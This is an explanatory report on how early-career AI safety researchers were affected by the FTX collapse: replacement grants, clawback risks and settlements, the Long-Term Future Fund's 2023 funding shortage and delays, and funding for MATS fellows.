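An AI safety researcher with a good record and two months of savings had a fair chance of replacing a promised FTX grant. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work, could make grants to individuals and intended to decide clear cases quickly. Nonlinear could help with rent in the meantime.

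People whose grants came through a regrantor may have had a harder time. When Open Philanthropy asked for what applicants had sent the Future Fund, some of these grantees would have had very little to attach, because the regrantor had written the recommendation. The regrantor could still vouch for them, but Open Philanthropy would have to decide for itself whether to fund someone with no publications for six months. Newcomers were especially likely to face this problem, since most of the small grants had come through regrantors.

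Borderline applicants also risked waiting longest. Open Philanthropy gave priority to people whose cases were both urgent and clearly strong. A student with three weeks of money left and an uncertain case met only the first condition, and Open Philanthropy was still deciding how strong an application now had to be. Nonlinear was the obvious alternative, but it had a small budget and had approved only about a quarter of its applications by early December, though the rest may have received money later.

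A grantee's subject could make them ineligible. Kettnaker's philosophy of computer science may well not have counted as work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy individually contacted some global health and animal welfare grantees who it thought might suit its other programmes, but it had no general offer for people outside its areas. Employees' pay depended on whether their employer applied in time and won enough funding to keep them on.

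News of the relief also spread mainly through the Effective Altruism Forum, where Nonlinear, Open Philanthropy and High Impact Professionals all posted their offers. Many Future Fund grantees read the forum, but a student who had met a regrantor at a university may not have, and could have missed the deadline for Nonlinear's offer.

These offers could do little for people who had not yet been promised funding. Fellows who started MATS that winter had expected to apply to the Future Fund when their programme ended, as had students who were getting to know a regrantor or who hoped for a second grant once they had results from the first. They had no lost grant to report, and relief funders treated them like any other applicant. Many could now turn only to the LTFF, which was about to receive far more applications.

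## The risk of having to repay grants already received

People who had received their Future Fund grants in full worried instead that FTX might demand the money back on behalf of its creditors, which is called a clawback. Even if no demand came, a researcher could lose months of work to this fear, since it is risky to pay rent with money you may have to return.

### How bankruptcy law can reach a grant

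When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people running it can recover some of the payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. Within days of the collapse, many grantees asked Molly, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, what this meant for them. She described two main kinds of claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so this period began on about 13 August. These claims are meant to stop a failing company from paying one creditor in full and leaving less for the others, and they can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. They do not fit grants well, because a pure gift does not repay a debt. But someone who signed a binding grant agreement in July and received the money in September looks much more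 like a creditor.

A fraudulent-transfer claim goes back two years, to November 2020, and so covers everything the Future Fund paid. The recipient need not have known of any fraud. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* gives two main grounds for a claim: that the company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return when it was insolvent or close to it. On either ground, a recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that they gave the company value for it.

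A lot therefore depended on whether research counts as value. One commenter on Molly's post doubted that it did, because charitable work puts no money back into FTX's accounts for its creditors. Another suggested that the grants had at least improved FTX's reputation, but accepted that this was a weak argument. The law protects some charitable gifts, but only those from a natural person to a qualifying organisation. The exception would not cover gifts from a company or gifts to an individual student, and it gives no protection if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

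The U.S. Code also sets a deadline for filing both kinds of claim, normally two years after the bankruptcy begins, which for FTX meant November 2024. The two-year look-back is just as firm. Kenter's *Two Means Two* explained that a Delaware bankruptcy court had refused to extend it even for compelling reasons of fairness.

Grantees also had to find out which entity had paid them. FTX's filing covered 134 entities, including Alameda Research, which had paid some grantees directly. The filing did not, at least at first, cover FTX Foundation, Inc., the non-profit that had paid others. Molly clarified that her warning about the 90 days did not yet apply to those grantees.

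This distinction gave less protection than it seemed to. If an FTX company had funded the foundation, FTX could try to recover the money from the foundation and then from the people it had paid. A commenter on *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced* (Molly, 2022) thought the foundation would have no defence because several of its directors had taken part in the fraud. But a grantee one step removed from FTX had an extra argument. The law protects a later recipient who gave value in good faith without knowing that the original payment could be undone, and a student could argue that the research the foundation had paid for counted as value.

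### A student with half the money left

Suppose a student received $20,000 in May 2022 to last a year and had spent half of it by November. A preference claim would fail because the payment came about three months too early. A fraudulent-transfer claim would be possible and could cover the whole $20,000, because spending the money is not in itself a defence.

| What the student does with the $10,000 | If FTX never sues | If FTX sues and wins the full $20,000 |
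|---|---|---|
| Spends it on research as planned | Owes nothing | Must find $20,000 |
| Freezes it | Can use it from November 2024 | Must find another $10,000 |
| Returns it, and FTX gives up all its claims | Is $10,000 poorer | Cannot happen |
| Returns it with no such agreement | Is $10,000 poorer | May have to pay some of it twice |

Freezing the money as a precaution would have taken away six months of living costs at the rate the student had been spending. Savings or help from parents might cover that, but a student without either would have to stop work or find another funder, for example through Open Philanthropy's call for applications.

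Returning the money carried legal and tax risks. Molly warned that anyone who repaid a grant needed a formal release of claims, or FTX could pursue them again. If an American student's grant counted as self-employment income for 2022 and they repaid $10,000 in 2023, they might still owe about $1,400 in Social Security and Medicare taxes on that amount and have no way to recover the tax. A commenter raised this risk in December 2022, with little time left to act before the tax year ended.

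A lawyer could help with all of this, but even a few hours of a specialist's time would use up a noticeable part of a $10,000 grant. Molly's team was preparing a list of lawyers for grantees, and a commenter pointed out that referral services in many parts of the United States offer a cheap first consultation. For a grant of this size, the best choice was probably to have one such consultation and wait. The student could then decide how much to freeze based on how easily they could replace it.

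### Whether it was right to keep the money

A grantee with a good legal defence might still be holding money that FTX had taken from its customers. On 12 November 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, argued that grantees had no duty to return money for work they had already done, just as an electricity company need not refund what FTX paid it. This argument is convincing for the $10,000 our student had spent, but much less so for the other $10,000, for which they had not yet done any work.

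The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, could decide fairly easily to give up its FTX money, because most of its $1.25 million grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. It returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative expenses. ARC thought the question was more complex for organisations that had already spent their grants and had poor prospects of raising more. Most newcomers on small grants were probably closer to that position than to ARC's.

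*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is the fullest account by an individual. Its author, Elizabeth, is a freelance researcher who received two grants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts, and had about a fifth of the money left in November. Her rule was to keep what she had earned or spent and give up the rest. She counted as spent any costs that a grant had committed people to, such as taxes, or the cost of moving home for someone who had quit a job and changed countries.

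She mainly argued that projects chosen by a thief should not benefit from the theft, however good they are, because a norm that excuses theft for good causes destroys the trust that makes people prosperous. She did not think people should ruin their lives to follow her example. Giving up the money had been easy for her because freelancing had taught her to keep savings and drop projects at short notice.

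A commenter on her essay thought individuals should have more freedom than charities not to repay grant money they had already spent. The commenter reasoned that a researcher who worked for six months gave up the chance to do other paid work, whereas a cancer charity that spends stolen money on cancer research has lost nothing, because it would have wanted to fund the research anyway.

The case for returning money weakened somewhat once it became clear that FTX could repay its customers. By May 2024 FTX expected to cover all their losses, partly because its shares in the AI company Anthropic had risen sharply in value, according to Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). But FTX valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, and Elizabeth noted that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold. Customers who had held bitcoin were still much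 worse off than if FTX had kept it safe.

### What FTX asked for

FTX announced a process for returning money voluntarily in December 2022. On 5 February 2023 it said it was sending confidential messages to politicians, political funds and other recipients of contributions from the company and its former leaders (Schwartz, 2023). It asked them to return the money by 28 February and reserved the right to sue anyone who did not. PYMNTS's *FTX Starts to Claw Back $93M in Political Donations to 200 Lawmakers* (2023) reported that interest would start only on the day FTX sued, so a grantee's debt would not grow before then. FTX also warned recipients that donating the money to a charity would not protect them.

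The announcement did not mention the Future Fund, so students could not easily tell whether it applied to them. Reuters spoke to Mark Felger, a lawyer contacted by about a dozen people in Europe and the United States who had each received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait. Felger could not yet tell how hard FTX would pursue smaller claims.

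Felger's callers held far more than a typical student. FTX had little to gain by suing students, even if the anonymous grantee who spoke to Reuters was right that hundreds of them had $10,000 to $50,000 each. Two hundred such students would have held $2 million to $10 million in total, and FTX would have needed 200 separate cases to recover it. One commenter put the rates of junior lawyers on the FTX case at $750 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, our student's $20,000 would pay for 20 to 27 hours of work.

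### Should another funder have insured grantees?

When Open Philanthropy asked affected grantees to apply for money, a reader suggested that it could instead promise to cover any clawbacks. The reader argued that a guarantee might cost little and would spare many people the stress of a possible clawback and the need to freeze money they could safely have used. If 100 students had each received $20,000, replacing all of it would cost $2 million, while a guarantee would cost $100,000 if FTX recovered the full amount from only five of them.

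The reader noted that a guarantee might also make clawbacks more likely, and another commenter gave an example. If a second-year philosophy graduate student negligently breaks your leg, you probably won't sue, because the student has no money and could escape the debt through bankruptcy. If you learn that the student is insured, you are much more likely to sue and less willing to settle for a small sum. A guarantee from Open Philanthropy would similarly put a funder with billions of dollars behind each student. If this led FTX to pursue half of the 100 students successfully, the cost would rise to $1 million, and many more students would face a lawsuit.

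The commenter still thought the idea had some merit, since even an expensive guarantee could cost less than replacing every grant. They also asked how the guarantee should treat people who felt morally obliged to return money that FTX could not legally recover. The funder might match whatever these people repaid from their own money, so that nobody could return a grant entirely at the funder's expense.

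Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer a guarantee against clawbacks, though it encouraged people worried about them to apply for ordinary funding. Not offering a guarantee was reasonable, because students' best protection was probably that they had too little money to be worth suing, and a guarantee might have encouraged lawsuits. But it did nothing to reassure them. A private promise to help in cases of hardship might have relieved some of the worry without that risk.

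### Settlements, letters and the deadline

FTX recovered most of its charitable money by agreement. *New York's Met Museum Agrees to Return $550K in FTX Donations* (2023) reported that the Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed in June 2023 to return $550,000 it had received in March and May 2022. Like our student's, those payments were outside the 90 days, but the museum still returned them in full.

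The largest settlement in effective altruism was with the two Effective Ventures charities, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects. They paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The American charity's share was about $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). Around $750,000 of that had been for the LTFF, but Effective Ventures confirmed that new donations would not go towards the settlement.

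Individuals got some good news from FTX's court papers for that settlement. In them, FTX called it uneconomical to sue the many smaller recipients to whom the charity had passed money, as a commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* pointed out. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had directed a $1.5 million grant of FTX money to other charities. It repaid $625,000 in a settlement in May 2024 and reported that, in return, those charities would not face clawbacks. BERI, the charity that received Open Philanthropy's grant for the second MATS cohort, returned all of its FTX money through a settlement.

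Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had a much harder time. It had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Its head, Oliver Habryka, spent months choosing a lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised him not to answer FTX's messages. Habryka later thought this advice was a mistake. Open Philanthropy declined to give Lightcone money for a settlement. FTX rejected Lightcone's offer and sued Lightcone in 2024.

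FTX worked through its list of over 1,200 charitable donations roughly from largest to smallest, and a smaller law firm, Landis, later handled the smaller ones. According to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), an independent review ordered by the bankruptcy court, FTX's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it recovered. By then FTX had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them, an average of up to $1.4 million each.

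Molly wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that she knew of many people and groups with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and that she could not tell what cutoff the lawyers were using. In 2022 she had said that demand letters were likely because they cost almost nothing to send, and this turned out to be right even for small grants.

FTX does not appear to have set up a hardship programme for these recipients. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008, the trustee who recovered money for his victims dropped or never brought 533 claims because the people concerned could show hardship. A similar offer from FTX in early 2023 could have let students stop worrying almost two years earlier.

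As the deadline approached in November 2024, FTX filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days, several of them against political committees and non-profits, according to White. There is no public report of FTX ever suing an individual early-career AI safety researcher over a grant. Some researchers may have repaid money quietly. FTX had proposed a simpler procedure for settling claims of up to $7 million, as *FTX Debtors Revise Settlement Proposal After Objection From U.S. Trustee* (2023) reported, so a student's settlement would have attracted little notice.

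In January 2025, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025) told grantees that they should now be safe unless FTX had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter did not extend the deadline. Our student could now spend the $10,000, more than two years after freezing it.

Some grantees gave their money away at this point. One commenter on *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* donated all of a small grant to global poverty charities. Elizabeth emailed FTX for months offering to return her remaining money. She received no reply, so she planned to donate it to Feeding America, a hunger charity that FTX's leaders had shown no interest in. Another grantee, in New Zealand, noted that the time limit there is six years, which would run until 2028 for a 2022 grant, but doubted that FTX would hire local lawyers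 to recover one person's salary.

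## The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023: a shortage of money and late answers

After the Future Fund closed, the LTFF was the main place where newcomers to AI safety could still apply at any time for small personal grants. It received more than twice as many applications a month in early 2023 as in late 2021, while its donors gave less. By July 2023 it had enough money for about one more month of grants, and some applicants were waiting months for an answer.

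### How the money ran short

The LTFF was already spending more than it received in 2022, when it took in $7.4 million. Linch Zhang has given two figures for what the fund paid out that year. A fundraising appeal he wrote with Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, put it at $12 million (Linch, 2023), while *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* put it at about $10 million (Zhang, 2023). The lower figure seems more likely, because the fund reported paying $12.16 million over the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. If the lower figure is right, the fund spent about $2.6 million more than it took in that year. The difference presumably came from savings, including what remained of the $4 million that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it at the end of 2021.

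Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 according to Linch, and about 45% according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on those sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That is between $3 million and $3.3 million.

The Future Fund had listed $3.9 million for the LTFF in June 2022, but most of it probably never arrived. FTX's court papers on its settlement with Effective Ventures' American charity show only about $750,000 for the LTFF. The charity's British counterpart returned another $4,246,503 of FTX money, according to a Charity Commission report that Habryka quoted. Nobody has published how much of this, if any, was for the LTFF.

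The fund's income also makes a full payment unlikely. Without Open Philanthropy's 40%, the LTFF took in about $4.4 million in 2022. If $3.9 million of that had come from the Future Fund, all the other donors together would have given only about $500,000 in the whole year. Yet in mid-2023, after a decline, donors were still giving about $120,000 a month. (This reasoning fails if the $7.4 million leaves out FTX money.)

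Parikh partly blamed the fall in donations on weak prices for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Other organisations that had lost FTX money were also looking for donors. He admitted that he had spent little time on the fund's own donors, and until that summer the LTFF had not offered to talk to its largest ones. One reader on LessWrong would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 immediately, but feared that AI safety work was helping to speed up AI development.

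The LTFF had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available across the field. Bergal and colleagues calculated that, under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Even so, it spent about $1 million a month in March, April and May 2023, and had $992,870 left on 3 July.

### The sum for six months

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer to match other people's donations, partly to make the fund less dependent on it. *EA Funds organisational update* set out the terms. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It would not match money from the field's largest funders, such as anyone who gave more than $20 million a year to reducing existential risk and related causes. The LTFF therefore depended mainly on small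 and medium-sized donors, and it could receive $3 less for every $1 they did not give.

Linch worked out what the fund needed for the six months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | $6.0M |
| Share of running costs | $0.2M |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2M** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7M |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4M |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1M** |
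| **Gap** | **$4.1M** |

To close the gap, donors had to give about $2 million more than expected. Open Philanthropy would match the first $1.05 million two to one, adding $2.1 million and using up the match. The remaining $0.95 million would be unmatched.

*EA Funds organisational update* had given a slightly smaller gap of $3.84 million, mainly because it left out running costs, and had asked donors for only $1.27 million more. That request was too low because it assumed Open Philanthropy would match all of the extra money. The match was limited, so donors would have needed to give nearly $1.8 million.

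By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, including very reliable promises. The match brought this to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month over six months. Zhang said the fund was no longer very short of money, though it could still spend only a little over half of what it wanted to. By 21 December donors had given enough to claim the full match, so the appeal brought in at least $5.25 million, about 85% of the target.

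Money that arrived in December was too late for someone whose savings would run out in September. Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful to the fund as $140 given three months later. A sceptical donor asked why, in that case, the LTFF did not give applicants half of what they had asked for and decide on the rest when more money came in. The donor would rather fund fourteen researchers imperfectly than ten in full.

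Zhang replied that living on a twelve-month grant was already hard, and that people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Some would leave for universities or companies, he said, and it might not even be possible to fund a graduate student for part of a term. He added that the fund could not plan around money that a donor was only considering giving.

The donor's argument has some merit, because three months of money is better than none. But if the fund had split grants, its managers would have had to decide on each person twice. The fund was taking about two months on average to answer applications, so a researcher on a three-month grant would have had to apply for the second half within a few weeks of starting.

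### Waiting for a decision

An applicant could be left waiting for a decision, for the fund to find money for an application it already considered good enough, or for payment after approval. There is much more evidence about slow decisions than about the other two delays.

The LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Most of its assessors had other jobs and gave the fund three to ten hours a week. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which also ran three other funds. A fund manager estimated that the LTFF had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. At 40 hours a week each, that is about 260 hours a month, or just under three hours for each of 90 applications. That time had to cover reading the application, checking references, getting a second opinion and replying to emails.

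Bergal, the chair, assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked most decisions while also working at Open Philanthropy. Zhang thought some of the fund's problems arose because Bergal was unsure whether her time was better spent at Open Philanthropy. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to applicants. She thought the fund had become much less reliable after the FTX collapse, which brought more applications, made each decision harder and left at least one manager with hardly any time for the fund.

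Half of the applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 had an answer within 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and Zhang put it at about two months in September 2023. A mean twice as long as the median implies that some people waited a very long time. For example, if the faster half of applicants waited 20 days on average, the slower half would have to wait an average of 100 days for the overall mean to be 60. In the earlier month-by-month example, a wait of 82 days was enough to leave a fellow with no money.

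These figures include quick rejections. The fund rejected about a quarter of applications at first sight in that period, which presumably lowered the median, so the typical person with a serious application probably waited longer than 29 days. A reader asked for separate figures for successful applicants but apparently got no answer.

The shortage of money also slowed decisions. Managers spent time looking for other funders for good applications they could not afford. The higher bar meant choosing between stronger candidates, and one manager thought this was making them deliberate more over each grant. Zhang was prioritizing fundraising and public communication over quick replies. This was reasonable for a fund with a month of money left, but applicants waited longer just when other funding was scarce.

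Applicants to the LTFF had few other places to go. Open Philanthropy had only one person working full time on grants for technical AI safety, and no open application form for such research. A grantmaker there estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. A manager at the LTFF expected that if the rest applied, most would either wait many months or quickly be told to try the LTFF.

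### Good enough, but on hold

In the summer of 2023, the LTFF put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it had more money. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising, but could not promise all of them. The applicants had no committed grants, as far as public accounts show, and some may not have known that the fund wanted to support them.

The managers thought they were turning down good work. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka, another manager, considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many MATS fellows were applying to continue their research.

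AI Safety Support, a small organisation run from Australia by JJ Hepburn, was one of the applicants still waiting. It offered newcomers coaching, a newsletter and an online chat group, and received and managed grants for other projects. It ran out of money before the LTFF reached a decision, and Hepburn announced in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that it was closing indefinitely. A few days later he learned that the decision was late because the fund was short of money. He reasoned that the fund would already have rejected an application below its normal bar.

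A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had spoken to someone who could have funded the whole organisation for a year. This person hesitated because the LTFF had still not decided, and assumed that the fund had money and must have found a problem with the project. If Hepburn had known the real reason for the delay, he could have passed it on.

A donation might not have saved the organisation, because Hepburn was also burnt out and did not want to run it when it next needed funding. But his account shows how silence from one funder can discourage another from giving. The LTFF could have avoided this by sending each applicant on hold a short email saying that it liked the project but could not yet pay for it. Sending these emails would have taken far less time than speeding up its decisions.

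A reader of the September discussion suggested going further and publishing the held applications so that other donors could fund them, and thought the LTFF's endorsement would be a strong signal to those donors. Publishing names would have required the applicants' consent, and some might have worried about appearing on a list of people the fund had not chosen first. The managers later published a list of hypothetical grants that the LTFF would narrowly reject. This helped donors see what their money could fund, but it did not help individual applicants who were waiting for an answer.

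### Waiting for payment

There is less evidence that the LTFF paid people late once it had approved their grants. The clearest case in its reports of an approved but unpaid grant is $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner, which the fund had not yet paid when Bergal and colleagues published their report. Turner was an established researcher whom the fund had supported several times before. The report does not include the approval date or the agreed start date, so the payment may not have been late.

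Between May 2023 and March 2024 the LTFF accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants. These totals don't show why the other 18 applicants had not been paid. Some may have been waiting for their money, while others may have taken a job or found another funder. In October 2023 the fund gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for research they had already done. They may have worked without pay while they waited for an answer, or applied only after finishing.

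Payments were slow partly because, after the managers chose a grant, staff at Effective Ventures had to check that the charity could legally make it and then arrange the transfer. One manager recalled that these staff preferred not to handle grants below about $2,000 because the paperwork cost too much, though the LTFF still gave one student $500 for a laptop in June 2023. The managers later wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals, had been legally complex and had often taken a disproportionate amount of time.

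### Was the fund failing at the basics?

In September 2023 a commenter named Ryan argued that the LTFF could not do the basic work of a funder. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, although the average wait was about two months, which meant that many people must have waited longer. It warned applicants that it might not meet their deadlines, but did not say that it might also miss its own. Ryan had heard that people sometimes had to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. He thought donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere if the fund could not fix this.

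Zhang called this criticism very fair. He said that, as a manager, he had often felt he did not have the basics under control, and suggested that donors who cared about speed might consider Manifund. Parikh agreed that the fund was too slow but thought the criticism unfair. In sixteen months its mostly part-time managers had assessed more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million in grants, while dealing with the effects of the FTX collapse. Parikh had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, and doubted that Ryan could know the LTFF was slower than they were.

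Two other commenters agreed with Parikh about speed. One, who had long raised money for non-profits, guessed that about 80% of foundations took longer than two months to reply. The other knew many people with grants from effective altruist funders and thought EA Funds was the fastest on average. These were impressions, but nobody in the discussion had better figures for the other funders.

The comparison with ordinary foundations is less reassuring for an individual. A charity that waits four months for a foundation usually has other income and can keep paying its staff, but a career changer with two months of savings may have to give up the project.

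One of the fund's managers argued that it would have been doing very well if the number of grants had not grown about fivefold in one or two years. That somewhat overstates the growth. The LTFF made about 20 grants a month between January 2022 and April 2023, compared with fewer than six a month in the second half of 2021, an increase of about three and a half times. Monthly applications had grown fivefold, but only when measured from 2020. Ryan accepted that a sudden increase could cause serious trouble for a couple of months, but thought that a fund should adapt to one that lasted eight months to two years.

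He suggested automatic deadline reminders and learned that the fund already had them. Zhang explained that once people ignore one deadline, it becomes easier to ignore the next. More reminders would not have helped much. The managers needed more time, or someone whose job was to make sure they answered.

Such a person would not have cost much. EA Funds spent about $700,000 a year to run four funds, which was 2% of the $35 million they paid out. Parikh's salary was about $100,000, roughly the size of three average LTFF grants. But the fund had trouble finding suitable people. Those who knew enough about alignment to judge the applications usually preferred to do research, and the fund could not promise a new chair that there would be enough money to make the job worthwhile.

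Parikh had a good defence of the fund's speed, given its staffing and the number of applications. Ryan's complaint about communication was harder to answer, and Parikh and Zhang accepted that the fund should have told applicants more accurately what to expect. A wrong date can do more harm than a slow answer, because applicants plan around the date they are given. Hepburn later said it was worse for a funder to promise an answer in 30 days and take 35 than to promise one in 90 and take 85.

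By September Zhang was spending about 95% of his working time on EA Funds, and several guest managers had joined to help with technical applications. The fund also changed its application form to warn people that it might miss their deadlines and encourage them to apply elsewhere. Clearing the backlog and making someone responsible for each deadline was one of its four highest priorities, though not the first.

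### The case for fixed rounds

Another proposal was to bring back the fixed rounds that the LTFF had dropped in June 2021. With rounds, part-time managers could set aside a few busy weeks for all the applications at once. One reply to Ryan recommended this if the fund could not hire more full-time staff within a few months. Bergal listed it as a possible remedy, but thought she was unlikely to push for such a large change in her last months as chair.

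Hepburn developed the idea in most detail. A fund would accept applications and donations for 90 days and then close to both. It would then know its budget and how many people had applied, so it could rank the applications against each other and fund as many as it could afford. It would have no reason to delay a good application in the hope that more money might arrive the following week. At the end it would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had given, so the people it rejected would know that money had been short.

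Someone from the LTFF objected that many of its most valuable grants needed a quick answer, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. A fixed date would delay the easy decisions and force the fund to reject promising applications it had not finished assessing. Hepburn accepted that his fund would not suit people who needed money quickly, and thought other funds should serve them.

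If the LTFF had held four rounds a year and taken six weeks to decide after each deadline, someone who needed money at a random time of year would have waited, on average, about six and a half weeks for the deadline and twelve or thirteen weeks in all. That is longer than the two-month average of 2023, but applicants would have known the date in advance and could have applied early, saved more or arranged other work. People who had just missed a deadline would have been most at risk, because they would have waited nineteen weeks.

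In 2023 the LTFF kept its applications open instead of taking them in rounds. Rounds would probably have been better for most applicants that year, because the fund could not keep its promises about dates and did not know how much money it would have. They would have worked best with a small reserve for urgent cases.

### Fewer grants after April 2023

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on the eleven months after the period that Bergal and colleagues had covered:

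| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 16 | 11 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Money paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out those dismissed at first sight | 50.0% | 23.7% |

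The LTFF paid 37% fewer grants a month in the later period and 36% less money. The average grant hardly changed, so the fund seems to have saved money mostly by supporting fewer people and projects.

An applicant's chance of success appears to have halved, but the fund may not have calculated the two acceptance rates in the same way. Its monthly averages imply that it received nearly 1,200 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. It paid 327 grants, about 28% of that number, but reported an acceptance rate of 37.4%. It may have excluded pending or withdrawn applications. In the later period it paid 141 grants and received 825 applications, so by the same measure the rate fell from 28% to 17%, which is a large drop but less than half.

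The averages also don't show how bad the late summer of 2023 was, because the first period includes ten months before the FTX collapse, when money was plentiful, and the second includes the months after donors had filled the match. Zhang and colleagues put the peak of the funding bar around September. Apart from a few grants they described separately, their public list shows eight grants totaling about $165,000 for September and nineteen totaling about $514,000 for October. The fund was probably releasing grants it had held until the appeal succeeded, although the list is incomplete and award dates may differ from decision dates.

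Some applicants the LTFF rejected may have found money elsewhere. One biosecurity grantee, for example, found most of a year's funding from other sources while the LTFF was still assessing the application, and then asked it for only the remaining $17,000. The lower acceptance rate could also reflect weaker applications, though the managers' comments that summer suggest that many were very good.

The LTFF did not publish separate acceptance rates for newcomers, but it kept funding some of them. In June 2023 it gave Bart Bussmann $9,057 to spend two months finding out whether technical alignment research suited him, and in August it gave Nathaniel Monson $70,000 to study for six months and move into the field. It also gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, although some managers had doubts about his research plans and about funding master's degrees in general. Mukobi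 later reported that the money had let him do research instead of part-time jobs. Four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him, and he finished his degree early and did not need the whole grant.

By the time of their report on the period to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues had lowered the LTFF's funding bar to about its early 2023 level. This was still the higher bar the fund had adopted after the FTX collapse.

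## Researchers leaving the MATS fellowship in 2023

The LTFF was short of money in the late summer of 2023, when 60 people were finishing the MATS fellowship. Many of them wanted to continue their research and had no salary. The organisers had suggested that the previous cohort apply to the LTFF or the FTX Future Fund after the fellowship. In the announcement for summer 2023, SERI MATS (2023) suggested the LTFF or Open Philanthropy.

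### Who paid for each phase

About 460 people applied for the summer, and the mentors accepted 69 of them. In its retrospective on the programme, MATS described three phases:

| Phase | Dates | Fellows | Place | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 to 30 June | 69 | Online | MATS |
| Research | 10 July to 1 September | 60 | 50 in person, mostly in Berkeley, and 10 remote | MATS |
| Extension | 18 September to 1 January | 25 | 16 in London, 2 in Berkeley, 7 remote | MATS for coaching and events; typically the LTFF or Open Philanthropy for a fellow's own funding |

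Open Philanthropy gave $1,240,840 for this cohort through AI Safety Support. A further $428,942 from Open Philanthropy went through BERI in June, the month training began, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023). The total of about $1.67 million was 27% less than the roughly $2.29 million in grants for the previous cohort, which had 57 fellows. Open Philanthropy had given $2,047,268 of that through BERI, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2023) records another $245,000 for an extension in London. Open Philanthropy did not divide the money for summer 2023 by phase, so some of it may also have supported the extension. (AI Safety Support had run out of money for its own services in 2023, but it evidently kept handling money for MATS. MATS (2023) told applicants for the next cohort that AI Safety Support would pay their stipends.)

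The funding shortage also kept some people from becoming fellows. MATS couldn't fund every place its mentors were willing to offer, so it gave each place to the mentor with whom it thought one more fellow would add the most value. An experienced mentor might receive four fellows before a newer one received any. An organiser told a reader that the choice of mentors also depended partly on funders' preferences, and that MATS was looking for other large donors so that it could support more speculative research.

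### Which fellows needed their own grant

MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied for the extension (26, according to its later retrospective). It chose them mainly on their mentor's endorsement, the grade of a written research plan, and whether they had found their own funding. A grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy paid for a fellow's research and also showed MATS that an outside funder thought well of it, so fellows still waiting for a funder's answer lacked both advantages.

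One commenter on the announcement thought that fellows mentored by John Wentworth would need an LTFF grant even to begin the research phase. Someone explained in reply that in the past they had needed one only for the extension, and that MATS otherwise treated them like other fellows. Some fellows needed no grant. About a third of the cohort were students, who could return to their degrees, and others had already secured funding or did not want to stay on. Fellows who had left a job or finished a degree and had no job offer were the most exposed.

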